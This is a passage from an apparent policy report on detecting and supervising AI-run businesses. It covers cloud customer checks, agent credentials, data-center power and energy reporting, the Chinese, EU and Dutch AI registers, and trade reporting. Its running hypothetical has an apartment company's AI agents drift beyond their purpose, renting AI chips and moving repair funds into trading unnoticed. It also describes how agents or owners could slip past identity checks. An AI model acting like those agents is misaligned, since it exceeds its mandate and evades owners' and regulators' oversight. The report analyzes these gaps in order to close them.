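| Usage | The account now rents AI chips around the clock | Weakly, because ordinary software can do the same |
| Change of control | Nothing, because the owner is the same | No |

It is normal for a cloud account to have no human logins, because customers write programs that start and stop machines at all hours. A provider that flagged every such account would mostly find ordinary businesses. A departure from the customer's stated purpose is a better sign that an AI agent is in charge. For example, a customer that says it keeps an archive of leases needs storage, but has no need for AI chips. Renting them would not prove that an agent was in charge, but a regulator concerned about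 drift would care more about the change of purpose.

Payment could lead a human to look at the order. If an H100 cost $2 an hour, 1,000 of them would cost about $1.5 million a month. Egan and Heim note that customers who spend tens of millions of dollars usually have to negotiate with a sales team. A salesperson might realize that nobody at the apartment company could explain the order. But the AI manager of the Stockholm café interviewed job applicants by phone, so an agent could probably handle a sales call. The salesperson also has little reason to discourage a large customer.

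The last step is the weakest because the Commerce Department's proposal called for a new check when an account gained a beneficial owner, and giving an AI agent the password does not add an owner. Banks also miss this change, however often they ask who owns the account, because the owner stays the same.

A rule could close this gap by requiring each business customer to name a person who can stop its agents, and by requiring the provider to speak to that person whenever the customer's bill grew tenfold. The conversation would have to be hard to delegate. An identity check alone might not be enough, because an owner who is used to approving her agents' requests might look into the camera without asking what the check was for.

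### Identifiers for AI agents

Since an agent's behavior reveals so little, another approach is to give agents credentials. Under Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's proposal, described earlier, registered algorithmic corporations would sign their transactions with a digital key. Cloud providers would be well placed to check these signatures, because most AI agents need computing. A provider could refuse any order that lacks a valid signature.

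The optional list of what each key permits would be especially useful here. If the apartment company's agent had a key that permitted up to $5,000 a month of storage, its first order for AI chips would fail until someone raised the limit, so the change of business would require a recorded decision. That record would be much less useful if another agent could raise the limit.

Cloud providers already let a customer issue a separate key to each program, with its own permissions, and can log which key sent each command. The log does not show whether the program is a fixed script or an AI agent, or which model the agent uses. A credential for agents would need to add both facts and the name of a responsible human. A bank could use the same credential to tell whether an account holder or her agent ordered a payment, which checking her passport cannot show.

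Any such scheme works only if the agent uses its own credential. If the owner has shared her password with the agent, the provider cannot tell the two apart. Providers could make sharing harder by requiring a physical security key at each login, but the owner might still press the key when the agent asks her to.

### Borrowed names, resellers and small accounts

Banks have dealt with evasive customers for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split large sums across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim recount that few banks complied with the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in both reports and attempts to avoid them.

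A cloud customer could likewise split its use among small accounts with several providers. Egan and Heim want providers to compare their customer lists, perhaps with private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Antitrust law may restrict this cooperation between competitors, though US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyberattacks. An agent that spread its orders across providers to collect discounts would produce the same pattern, so a match would justify asking the customer about its accounts but not penalizing it.

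The November 2026 rule has a similar gap, because it adds up computing only within a data center or across centers that operate as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s from each of two unconnected centers, and neither center had other such customers, the company would use 8 million units of processing performance at each, below the threshold of 12 million.

Identity checks also work only if the named customer is the real one. Some companies and groups that commented on Commerce's early plans predicted that skilled hackers would evade verification. A paid nominee could also pass the checks, as happens on Britain's company register. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that the new federal ownership register would help reveal who is behind shell companies, but the Treasury has since exempted US companies from it. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials investigate some customers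 directly, which is feasible only while few customers are large enough to matter.

Resale puts another company between the provider and the user. The provider sees one large customer with varied and unpredictable needs, and only the reseller knows who is using the service. If one of the reseller's customers also resells, even the reseller may not know who the final users are. The Commerce Department's proposal tried to pass the duty to identify customers down this chain, but every company in it would have profited from not asking too much.

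Customers could also have avoided the checks by signing up with a foreign subsidiary of an American provider. Commerce excluded those subsidiaries from its proposal after several companies argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. The November rule is much stronger on this point because it applies to the chips wherever they are, including after a resale. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion.

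### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Most of the comments on Commerce's early plans warned of substantial costs. Experience in banking suggests that they could be high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. Commerce replied that many providers already collected the information it wanted, and it let each provider design its own program. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme would affect only a few customers, all rich enough to bear the cost. Their argument is convincing for a scheme to find developers of the most advanced models, but it would not hold for one that covered ordinary AI-run companies, because the government would have to set a much lower threshold.

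Companies also keep trade secrets and personal data in the cloud, and may not want their provider to monitor them. Relying on billing records partly addresses this worry, because the provider already has them. Collecting passport details and home addresses would add a risk, because the provider would be storing them for the first time and someone could steal them. The Commerce Department dropped national identification numbers from its proposal as unduly burdensome and unnecessary, while Egan and Heim would collect them from the largest customers.

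The objection that foreign customers would leave is harder to answer. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) accepts that foreign hackers are a threat and cites Volt Typhoon, a group that stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years. But it warns the government not to undermine the cloud's role in commerce. Egan and Heim share some of this concern. They oppose a full ban on Chinese customers, which could push China to build its own capacity, and they want other countries to adopt similar checks so that customers gain less by moving.

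They also point out that renting out computing power has an advantage over selling chips, because a provider can cut off a cloud account at any moment but nobody can recall an exported chip. A provider could likewise suspend a company whose agents nobody seemed to supervise, though for the apartment company this might also stop the agents from answering a tenant about a broken boiler.

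## Power connection and energy reports for large data centers

A cloud provider usually has to apply to a utility for power long before it opens a very large data center. Once the site is running, the utility meters its electricity use for billing. An official with access to these records could learn that a large computing site exists and estimate how much it can compute, without relying only on the operator's word.

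### From application to energization

A large load is a single electricity customer, such as a data center, big enough to need special study before it connects to the grid. Suppose a developer wants to build a data center that draws up to 100 megawatts (MW).

The developer, or a utility acting for it, first applies for 100 MW at a particular site. Engineers then simulate how the new demand would affect voltages and power flows, and estimate the cost of any upgrades. Next, the two sides sign an agreement that fixes the maximum demand and who pays for the upgrades. Finally, the utility turns on the supply, a step called energization. Many data centers start well below their maximum and expand later.

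| Step | Main documents | Who can usually read them |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Megawatts requested, location, proof of a right to use the land | The utility and the grid operator |
| Study | Simulation results, list of upgrades, estimates of cost and time | The developer, the utility and the grid operator |
| Agreement | Maximum demand, deposits, conditions for cutting the supply | The parties, and regulators if someone must file it |
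| Energization | Meter readings, and sometimes hourly forecasts and live data | The utility and the grid operator |

Neighbors and journalists see little of this. They often learn more from a zoning application or an air permit for backup generators.

### Duplicate applications in Texas

A developer may apply for power connections in several places for one data center and build wherever power is available first. Utilities then plan for demand that never arrives, and other customers may pay for unused power lines. Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 partly to prevent this.

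The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers new or expanded connections that bring a single site above 75 MW, though the state's utility commission may lower that threshold. The applicant must tell the utility about any substantially similar request it has elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it has a right to use the land and, once it is connected, describe any large backup generators.

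If a developer applied for 100 MW in both Dallas and Houston but meant to build only one site, it would have to tell both utilities so, though it would not have to mention an application in Oklahoma. The act also doesn't require applicants to disclose who owns them, so two project companies with the same hidden owner could each report having no other request.

The applicant may anonymize commercially sensitive details. The utility may share the disclosure about duplicates only with the commission and ERCOT, the state's grid operator. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains is exempt from the public-records law, so only officials can use the disclosures to find duplicates.

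The commission voted on March 12, 2026, to publish a draft of the detailed rule (Boldt, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* gave mid-2026 as the target for a final version. The draft included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for the 100 MW site. Customers would also have to post financial security, and would get the full remaining balance back only after running at their contracted peak for five years (Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*). These terms should discourage speculative applications, but they would also give an owner a reason to keep consumption high, whatever the computers were doing.

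### The federal large-load proceeding

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, to consider national rules for connecting large loads. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* describes these as loads above 20 MW. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to each defend their existing terms or propose better ones, instead of writing one national rule.

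Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that this approach makes the orders easier to defend against states, which regulate retail electricity sales. The six regions and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's demand. ERCOT is not one of the six, so only the state regulates most large Texas sites.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, the operator of a grid that includes northern Virginia, suggests a threshold of 50 MW. It would cover new commercial or industrial customers at a single site that connect at more than 69 kilovolts and do not share a connection with a power plant. FERC suggested that PJM might require:

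- disclosure of any substantially similar request for the same customer
- an application fee, and deposits or milestones that become more demanding as the study advances
- a study that takes no more than 60 to 90 days
- hourly forecasts and live data once the site is running
- equipment that lets PJM disconnect the site remotely in an emergency
- a searchable public list of the grid upgrades that large loads need, with their costs

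The public list could help outsiders notice a planned site, because a costly new substation suggests a large customer. But the formal applicant may be a utility that serves the data center, so even a complete list might not name the company that will use the computers.

Grid operators had until August 17 to respond but could ask for up to 90 more days, according to NASUCA (2026), an association of state consumer advocates. In October FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan, which would have cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

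By November 19, five of the grid operators had submitted proposed reforms to FERC (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested for large loads alone. The new disclosures are not binding until FERC accepts the proposals.

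### Yearly energy reports

Connection rules mostly cover new sites, while energy surveys cover existing ones. The surveys are further along in Europe than in the United States.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. They include the site's owner and operator, floor area, electricity and water use, and server capacity. The reports go into a European database, but the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. Outsiders therefore cannot use the database to check whether a particular site filed.

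The U.S. government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), began with a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked whether it planned to collect more. The EIA's administrator replied that a second voluntary survey would follow and that the results would help shape a mandatory national one. On November 27, 2026, the agency proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 filers (Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026)). The comment period closes on January 26, 2027.

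Researchers currently have to estimate electricity use that operators could report. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses expected equipment shipments to project that data centers will use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 US data centers use roughly 82 terawatt-hours a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). That is an average of about 23 MW each. Many existing sites would probably be too small for the Texas and FERC rules, even if those rules applied to them, but well above the EIA's proposed threshold.

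### From megawatts to training computation

Suppose an official learns that the 100 MW site is running and wants to know whether it could train a frontier model. The state laws on frontier AI begin at 10^26 operations. The official can make a rough estimate with four assumptions:

1. The site draws 100 MW around the clock, and 80 percent of it reaches the computing equipment. The rest goes to cooling and other overhead. The computers therefore get 80 MW.
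2. All the equipment serves AI, and the chips are Nvidia H100s. Each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The site then has about 57,000 chips.
3. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that. Together they perform about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second.
4. The whole site works on one training run. It reaches 10^26 operations in about 51 days.

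Small changes in the assumptions have a large combined effect.

| Assumption | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 100 MW actually drawn | 50 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Share that reaches computing equipment | 60 percent | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Share of that equipment used for AI | 50 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Number of H100s | 10,700 | 57,000 | 68,000 |
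| Share of peak speed achieved | 30 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | 360 days | 51 days | 34 days |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and newer chips that do more work per watt would shorten each of the three times. A utility's records would resolve the uncertainty in only the first row.

Under the middle assumptions, a site at the Texas threshold of 75 MW could reach 10^26 operations in a little over two months, and one at FERC's threshold of 50 MW in just over three. A 1 MW site would need about 14 years. The Texas and FERC thresholds were chosen to protect the grid, but they are also reasonable for finding sites that could train a frontier model.

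### Whose computers, and for what?

The megawatt figure does not show who rents the computers. If the apartment company rented 1,000 H100s, the chips would need about 1.75 MW including cooling, less than 2 percent of the site's power, and the utility would see only the data center's bill. If the company instead installed the chips in its own building, the building would be large enough for the EIA's proposed survey, and the company would be listed as a data center operator.

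Total consumption also does not show whether a site is training models or running finished ones, though the pattern over time may help. Maksimov (2026) explains in *Information Is Power* that demand can jump or fall in under a second during training, as the system alternates between computing and saving its progress. Demand from people using a finished model is steadier and follows their daily habits. An ordinary monthly bill shows neither pattern, and conventional grid instruments can be too slow to capture the fastest changes, so FERC raised the possibility of better ones. Even with better instruments, a battery could smooth out the jumps, and a site with many tenants would mix their patterns together.

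The computers in a large data center may not be running AI, since cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud services also use a great deal of power. Published company figures rarely show which of these the power is used for. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported figures for their data centers separately from the rest of their operations.

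This makes electricity use a poor signal of drift. If agents at the 100 MW site moved half its chips from safety research to securities trading, the meter reading might not change.

### How sites stay obscure

Developers often conceal their identity by using project companies with uninformative names. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Google had sought tax breaks for a data center in Midlothian, Texas, through a company called Sharka LLC, and that residents learned only later that Google was involved. An energy filing from such a company could be accurate without identifying the developer. The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes a public database naming every company involved in a project, including shell companies, lenders and the eventual users of the computers.

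Local officials may know the name but be unable to reveal it. Climate XChange, a group that advises on state climate policy, describes non-disclosure agreements that bar state and local governments from publishing any details of a project. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop The Oregonian from obtaining records of how much water Google's data centers used. It dropped the case the next year and released the figures.

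On-site generation hides some of a data center's electricity consumption from the utility. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 gas turbines from the air at xAI's data center in Memphis, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. An estimate of the site's computing based only on its grid connection would have been too low. Texas law requires notice of some arrangements between data centers and existing power plants and covers backup generators, but a site that never connects to the grid files no connection request. An energy survey is better here because it can cover on-site generation at every data center.

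Developers could also avoid a threshold by splitting a project. A developer could build three 70 MW sites in Texas, 210 MW in all, without any of them reaching 75 MW. FERC's suggested definition counts all the connections at a single site together, which would stop developers from avoiding the threshold by dividing one site's load among several connections, but not by building separate sites a few miles apart. Companies with several sites can also shift work between them when power prices change, so a falling meter reading in one state may only mean that the computing has moved to another.

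Officials also have to distinguish real projects from speculative ones. PJM's peak demand is forecast to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30,000 MW, but PJM acknowledges great uncertainty about the forecast. One of its utilities, ComEd, expected 11,000 MW of added demand by 2040, more than double its figure from the year before. It is unclear how much of this demand reflects actual plans. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) calls demand that may never appear "phantom" load and proposed leaving large loads out of forecasts unless there was evidence such as financial commitments, a right to the land and disclosure of duplicate requests.

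### The case for data center transparency

*Information Is Power*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in July 2026, compares the lack of data with the 1973 oil crisis, when the government depended on figures that energy companies volunteered and many Americans doubted that the oil shortage was real. Congress responded by creating agencies to collect energy data, including the forerunner of the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

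Maksimov argues that grid operators now face a similar problem. If they underestimate a data center's demand, they risk blackouts, and if they overestimate it, they waste money on power plants and fuel. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centers to disconnect and switch to their own generators. The grid suddenly had too much electricity, and operators had to cut power plant output quickly to avoid wider outages. Investigators of such events often have to rely on instruments near a data center because the site has none.

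In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert over data centers and urged grid companies to collect detailed information about them. But data centers themselves do not have to follow NERC's standards, because they are customers of the grid rather than operators.

Maksimov therefore recommends two changes:

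- Congress should fund a mandatory EIA survey that separates computing, cooling, on-site generation, and the power used for training and for running models.
- FERC and NERC should apply reliability standards to large loads, so that owners have to supply technical models, forecasts and live consumption data.

Grid safety alone is a strong reason to require these reports. For oversight of AI, the split between training and use would be the most valuable item, because no meter can provide it reliably. It would also be the hardest to verify, because a developer's agents could classify a run as they liked unless someone compared the report with the site's load pattern or computing logs.

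### Trade secrets and security

Operators regard detailed energy figures as proprietary. According to the AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms*, which criticizes this secrecy, developers argue that disclosure could alert competitors, threaten national security and weaken their position in negotiations over tax incentives.

The commercial worry is reasonable before construction, because a landowner who knows that Google wants a field will ask for more money, and a rival may try to secure the same grid capacity. After the site opens, anyone can see the building and its power lines. The site's exact power consumption could still help a rival estimate how many chips it holds, much as the official did above, but such an uncertain estimate would be less useful to a competitor than the developer's research plans. The argument for keeping tax incentives secret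 is weaker, since the public pays for them and has an interest in knowing who receives them.

The strength of the security argument depends on the type of information. Someone planning an attack could use a site's protection settings or the controls for disconnecting it remotely, so grid operators have good reason to keep those secret. Yearly electricity use and the name of the operator would help an attacker much less. Maksimov suggests that the EIA could combine and anonymize its figures before publishing them. This would protect individual companies, but outsiders could not see that a particular site had doubled its consumption.

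## Registers of algorithms and AI systems in China and the European Union

China and the European Union want companies to register their AI systems. An electricity meter can show that a data center is busy, but not which AI systems run there or what they decide. China has made internet companies file their recommendation algorithms since 2022 and their generative AI services since 2023. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, but the database will probably not open until the second half of 2027. These registers cover software regardless of who runs it, unlike Delaware's draft register, which would list companies with an AI manager.

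### Who files in China

A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show or offer a user, for example by ordering the posts in a feed. China's rules on these algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022, and apply to any organization that uses one in an internet service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Only algorithms with "public opinion characteristics" and "social mobilization capabilities" require a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

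The 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, added a second filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a chatbot provider files the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with a provincial office. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers only with its local office. Either way, the product must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The public would not learn which model a company's product uses under any of the American regimes described so far.

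The list of generative services grew quickly, from 64 entries in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 services and 435 locally registered apps by the end of 2025. The totals reached 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April 2026. These figures are cumulative, so they don't show how many services and apps still operate.

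### What the public sees and what the regulator gets

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the first 30 algorithm filings published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. A public entry was usually a single page with six short answers. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". This description may well be accurate, but someone who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed it.

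Companies give the regulator more information in confidential forms, and Sheehan and Du found screenshots of these forms in the register's user manual. Companies must list every data set they used to train the algorithm and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload an assessment of its security. Other pages of the form cover the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks, but the manual does not show the questions on them. Companies apparently do not have to hand over their code, contrary to some early reports.

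It is less clear how much officials can do with these filings. At one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language.

Scholars also disagree about whether officials merely record the filings or approve them. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two accounts. Angela Zhang reports that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, officials have a reason to read each filing closely before a service opens, but less reason to reread it afterward.

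Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file, or files false information, can be fined only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Regulators can also suspend updates to its service, which would cost a large platform far more.

The main gap for AI-run organizations is that the duty to file depends on a system's influence over the public. If the apartment company operated in China and offered tenants a chatbot built on a filed model, it would have to register the chatbot. The agents that moved its repair money into trading would probably need no filing, because they do not address the public. Algorithms that manage workers are a partial exception. The 2022 rules also deal with software that assigns orders to delivery drivers, and some companies' filings describe how they limit harm to the drivers.

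### The EU's database of high-risk systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, where certain uses of AI count as high-risk. A company that develops such a system and sells it or uses it under its own name must register it first. Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems, but private companies need not, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are registered in national databases instead.

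The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what each must file.

| Who files | Main contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, whether it is still on sale, the countries where it is available, a declaration that it complies with the Act, and instructions for use |
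| Provider that judges its own system not high-risk | Contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, the exemption it relies on, and whether it is still on sale |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection |

Most of this information will be public and machine-readable, so a journalist could download the database every month and see which entries had changed. The European Commission's *Article 71* also requires the name of a human who is responsible for the registration and can legally represent the company. An official who finds something odd will have a person to call, even if AI agents run the company.

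Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the EU register that only the Commission and national supervisors can read, and their providers do not have to file instructions for use. Secrecy can be reasonable for a system that detects forged passports, since forgers could learn from the entry, but it also keeps outsiders from checking agencies whose decisions people can rarely refuse.

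Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows how the duty might apply to an AI-run business. Its AI manager, Mona, hires staff, and recruitment is one of the high-risk uses, so Andon Labs would have to register the hiring system if it counts as Mona's provider. It would not have to include Mona's purchasing of supplies in the entry, because that is not a high-risk use. If the café had bought its AI manager from another company, it would be a private deployer and would not have to register anything.

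### Providers who judge their own systems

A provider can decide that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk after all. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

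- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves work that a human has already finished
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews the result
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before launch, show it to any national authority that asks, and register the system.

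The Commission wanted to drop this registration in the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become an enforcement loophole. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the registration but no longer requires it to include the countries where the system is available or a short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk. An entry will therefore state, for example, that a system does preparatory work, but not why the provider believes that.

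### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for the areas in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But it did not postpone the duty to register in Article 49. Henning (2026) points out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that companies might therefore have had to register by August 2, 2026, about a year before the database was due to exist. A company could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies. Few companies are likely to register before late 2027.

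Many existing systems may never appear in the EU register. The high-risk rules will cover a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that this gives companies an incentive to market their riskiest systems early (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Mona was already hiring in 2026. If Andon Labs rewrote only her instructions after 2027, it could argue that the design had not changed, even if the new instructions gave her much more authority.

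### Notice of the largest models

A separate duty, in force since August 2025, covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider has not notified it, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

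The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and in the three state laws. A developer running 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach it in about 29 days. The lower threshold suits current methods better, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below 10^26, according to Jared Kaplan. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve, without a new law.

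The apartment company's agents could train a model past that threshold without having to give notice if the model could only predict share prices and the company never sold it, because it would not be a general-purpose model on the market.

### How the two registers compare

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To control what reaches and influences the public | To protect health, safety and fundamental rights |
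| Publicity | A short public entry and a longer confidential filing | Mostly public, except for policing, migration and similar uses |
| Verification | Officials receive a security assessment and may in effect approve the service | The provider proves its identity and declares that the system complies, while biometric systems also need an outside certificate |
| Updating | Within ten working days of a change | Entries must be "kept up to date", with no number of days |

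The EU's supervisors will have stronger powers to check entries than this suggests. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office can enter its premises, examine its records, question its staff and order access to the system. If the company refuses an inspection, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. California's frontier AI law itself gives no such powers to the office that receives incident reports. But EU inspectors can visit only a few companies, and an ordinary-looking entry gives them little reason to choose the company that filed it.

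### From advising managers to deciding for them

Suppose a software company registers a system that recommends which job applicants an employer should interview. In January, managers at one employer change 30 of every 100 recommendations. By December they change one in 100, because they have stopped reading the applications. The system now determines who is interviewed, although nobody decided that it should.

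The EU database would probably not show this change in the managers' habits. An entry gives the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials, and these have not changed. The provider should also register any substantial modification, but that means a change to the system itself. The European Commission advises that an AI system's evolution normally has no legal consequences unless it amounts to such a modification.

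If the employer is a city, it must keep the summary of its rights assessment up to date, while a private employer has no entry to update. Someone who reviewed the city's assessment honestly might notice that human oversight had become a formality.

The move from advice to decisions matters most for a system whose provider claimed an exemption, because the exemption requires that the system not materially influence decisions. Suppose a program only checks whether applications are complete, and its provider registers it as preparatory. Managers then stop reading the applications it marks incomplete and reject them all. Without the deleted summary, the public entry contains only a category. The summary might have said that a manager reads each application, and a rejected applicant or a journalist could have tested that claim.

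A Chinese filing would not show the change any better. The public description of how the algorithm works would stay the same, and no update would be required if the filing were still accurate. The confidential security assessment might describe the human's role, but its contents are unknown.

A more useful entry would include how often humans change the system's recommendations. In the invented example, the figure would have fallen from 30 percent to 1 percent within a year. A fall could also mean that the system had improved, so an official would still have to ask the managers why it fell. The deployer would have to supply the figure, because the provider may never see what happens to the system's recommendations.

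### Missing entries in the Dutch register

The Netherlands has run a national register of government algorithms since December 2022. The minister responsible told parliament that she had not wanted to wait until everything was perfect and the government had identified all its algorithms (Tweede Kamer, 2023). In a Leiden University thesis on the register's early data, Janssen found many missing or unclear values.

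The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (October 2024) found that 70 government organizations had used 433 AI systems, of which 5 percent were in the register. Not every system needed an entry, so this figure overstates the failure. But even if none of the 167 experimental systems needed one, at most 8 percent of the other 266 were registered. The organizations had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half of their systems. The auditors also concluded that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which could weaken an EU rule that lets providers judge the risk of their own systems.

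The Algorithm Register has since improved. By its own statistics, it grew from 1,034 entries in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, though these figures don't show how many entries are still missing. Each entry gives the date of its last change, so readers can find old entries, but an old date may mean either that the algorithm stayed the same or that nobody updated the entry.

Officials omit some systems because they do not know their organization uses them. A survey in the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that Dutch municipalities have limited oversight of their AI systems, and that only a few local audit bodies look into them. The owner of the apartment company would have the same difficulty, since she would not know that her agents had started to trade. A registration prepared by the agents themselves might be more complete, but only if someone had told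 them to list every system rather than just comply with as little effort as possible.

### Paperwork without insight?

Critics can point to the Weibo entry as evidence that a company can comply with a register and reveal almost nothing. A more fundamental objection is that a longer form would not help much, because even developers often cannot explain why a complex model produces a particular result. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus provided more time but made mostly cosmetic changes.

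Before China created its register, Sheehan and Du argue, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a thin outline of the important algorithms can show them where they lack information and help them demand more. China's early attempts to control the internet also looked clumsy and futile, they note, but the government tightened its rules as it learned about the industry. A state can also use such knowledge to suppress criticism.

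The reply is convincing for an investigator who already has a complaint. If a rejected applicant in Stockholm suspected that Mona had treated her unfairly, an official could use the database entry to find the provider, call the human named in it and ask for the system's records, even if the entry didn't explain how the model works. The entry would help much less in noticing drift before anyone complained, unless the official could compare it with another record, as the Dutch auditors could when they asked each organization what it was using.

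Testing a system and documenting its risks can take months, while a registration form mostly repeats what the provider has already written. Deleting the summary therefore saves little effort. The provider of an exempt system must still write the full assessment, and the Omnibus removed only the requirement to condense it into a few sentences for the public.

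## Machine-readable trade reporting: swap repositories and the Consolidated Audit Trail

An entry in a register of AI systems can stay accurate while the company that filed it changes its business. Financial regulators supplement such descriptions with a standard electronic record of each trade. In the United States, swap data repositories hold records of derivatives, and the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) tracks orders for shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives them. These systems are the closest existing model for supervising an organization through a continuous record of its conduct, though each took more than a decade to work roughly as planned.

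### How a swap reaches a repository

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks traded most swaps privately, and no regulator could see who owed what to whom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every swap to be reported to a repository, a company that stores the records and gives regulators access to them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) writes the rules for most swaps, and the SEC writes them for swaps on a single company's shares.

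Suppose the apartment company's agents agree an interest rate swap with a bank. Under rules the CFTC adopted in 2020, the report works like this:

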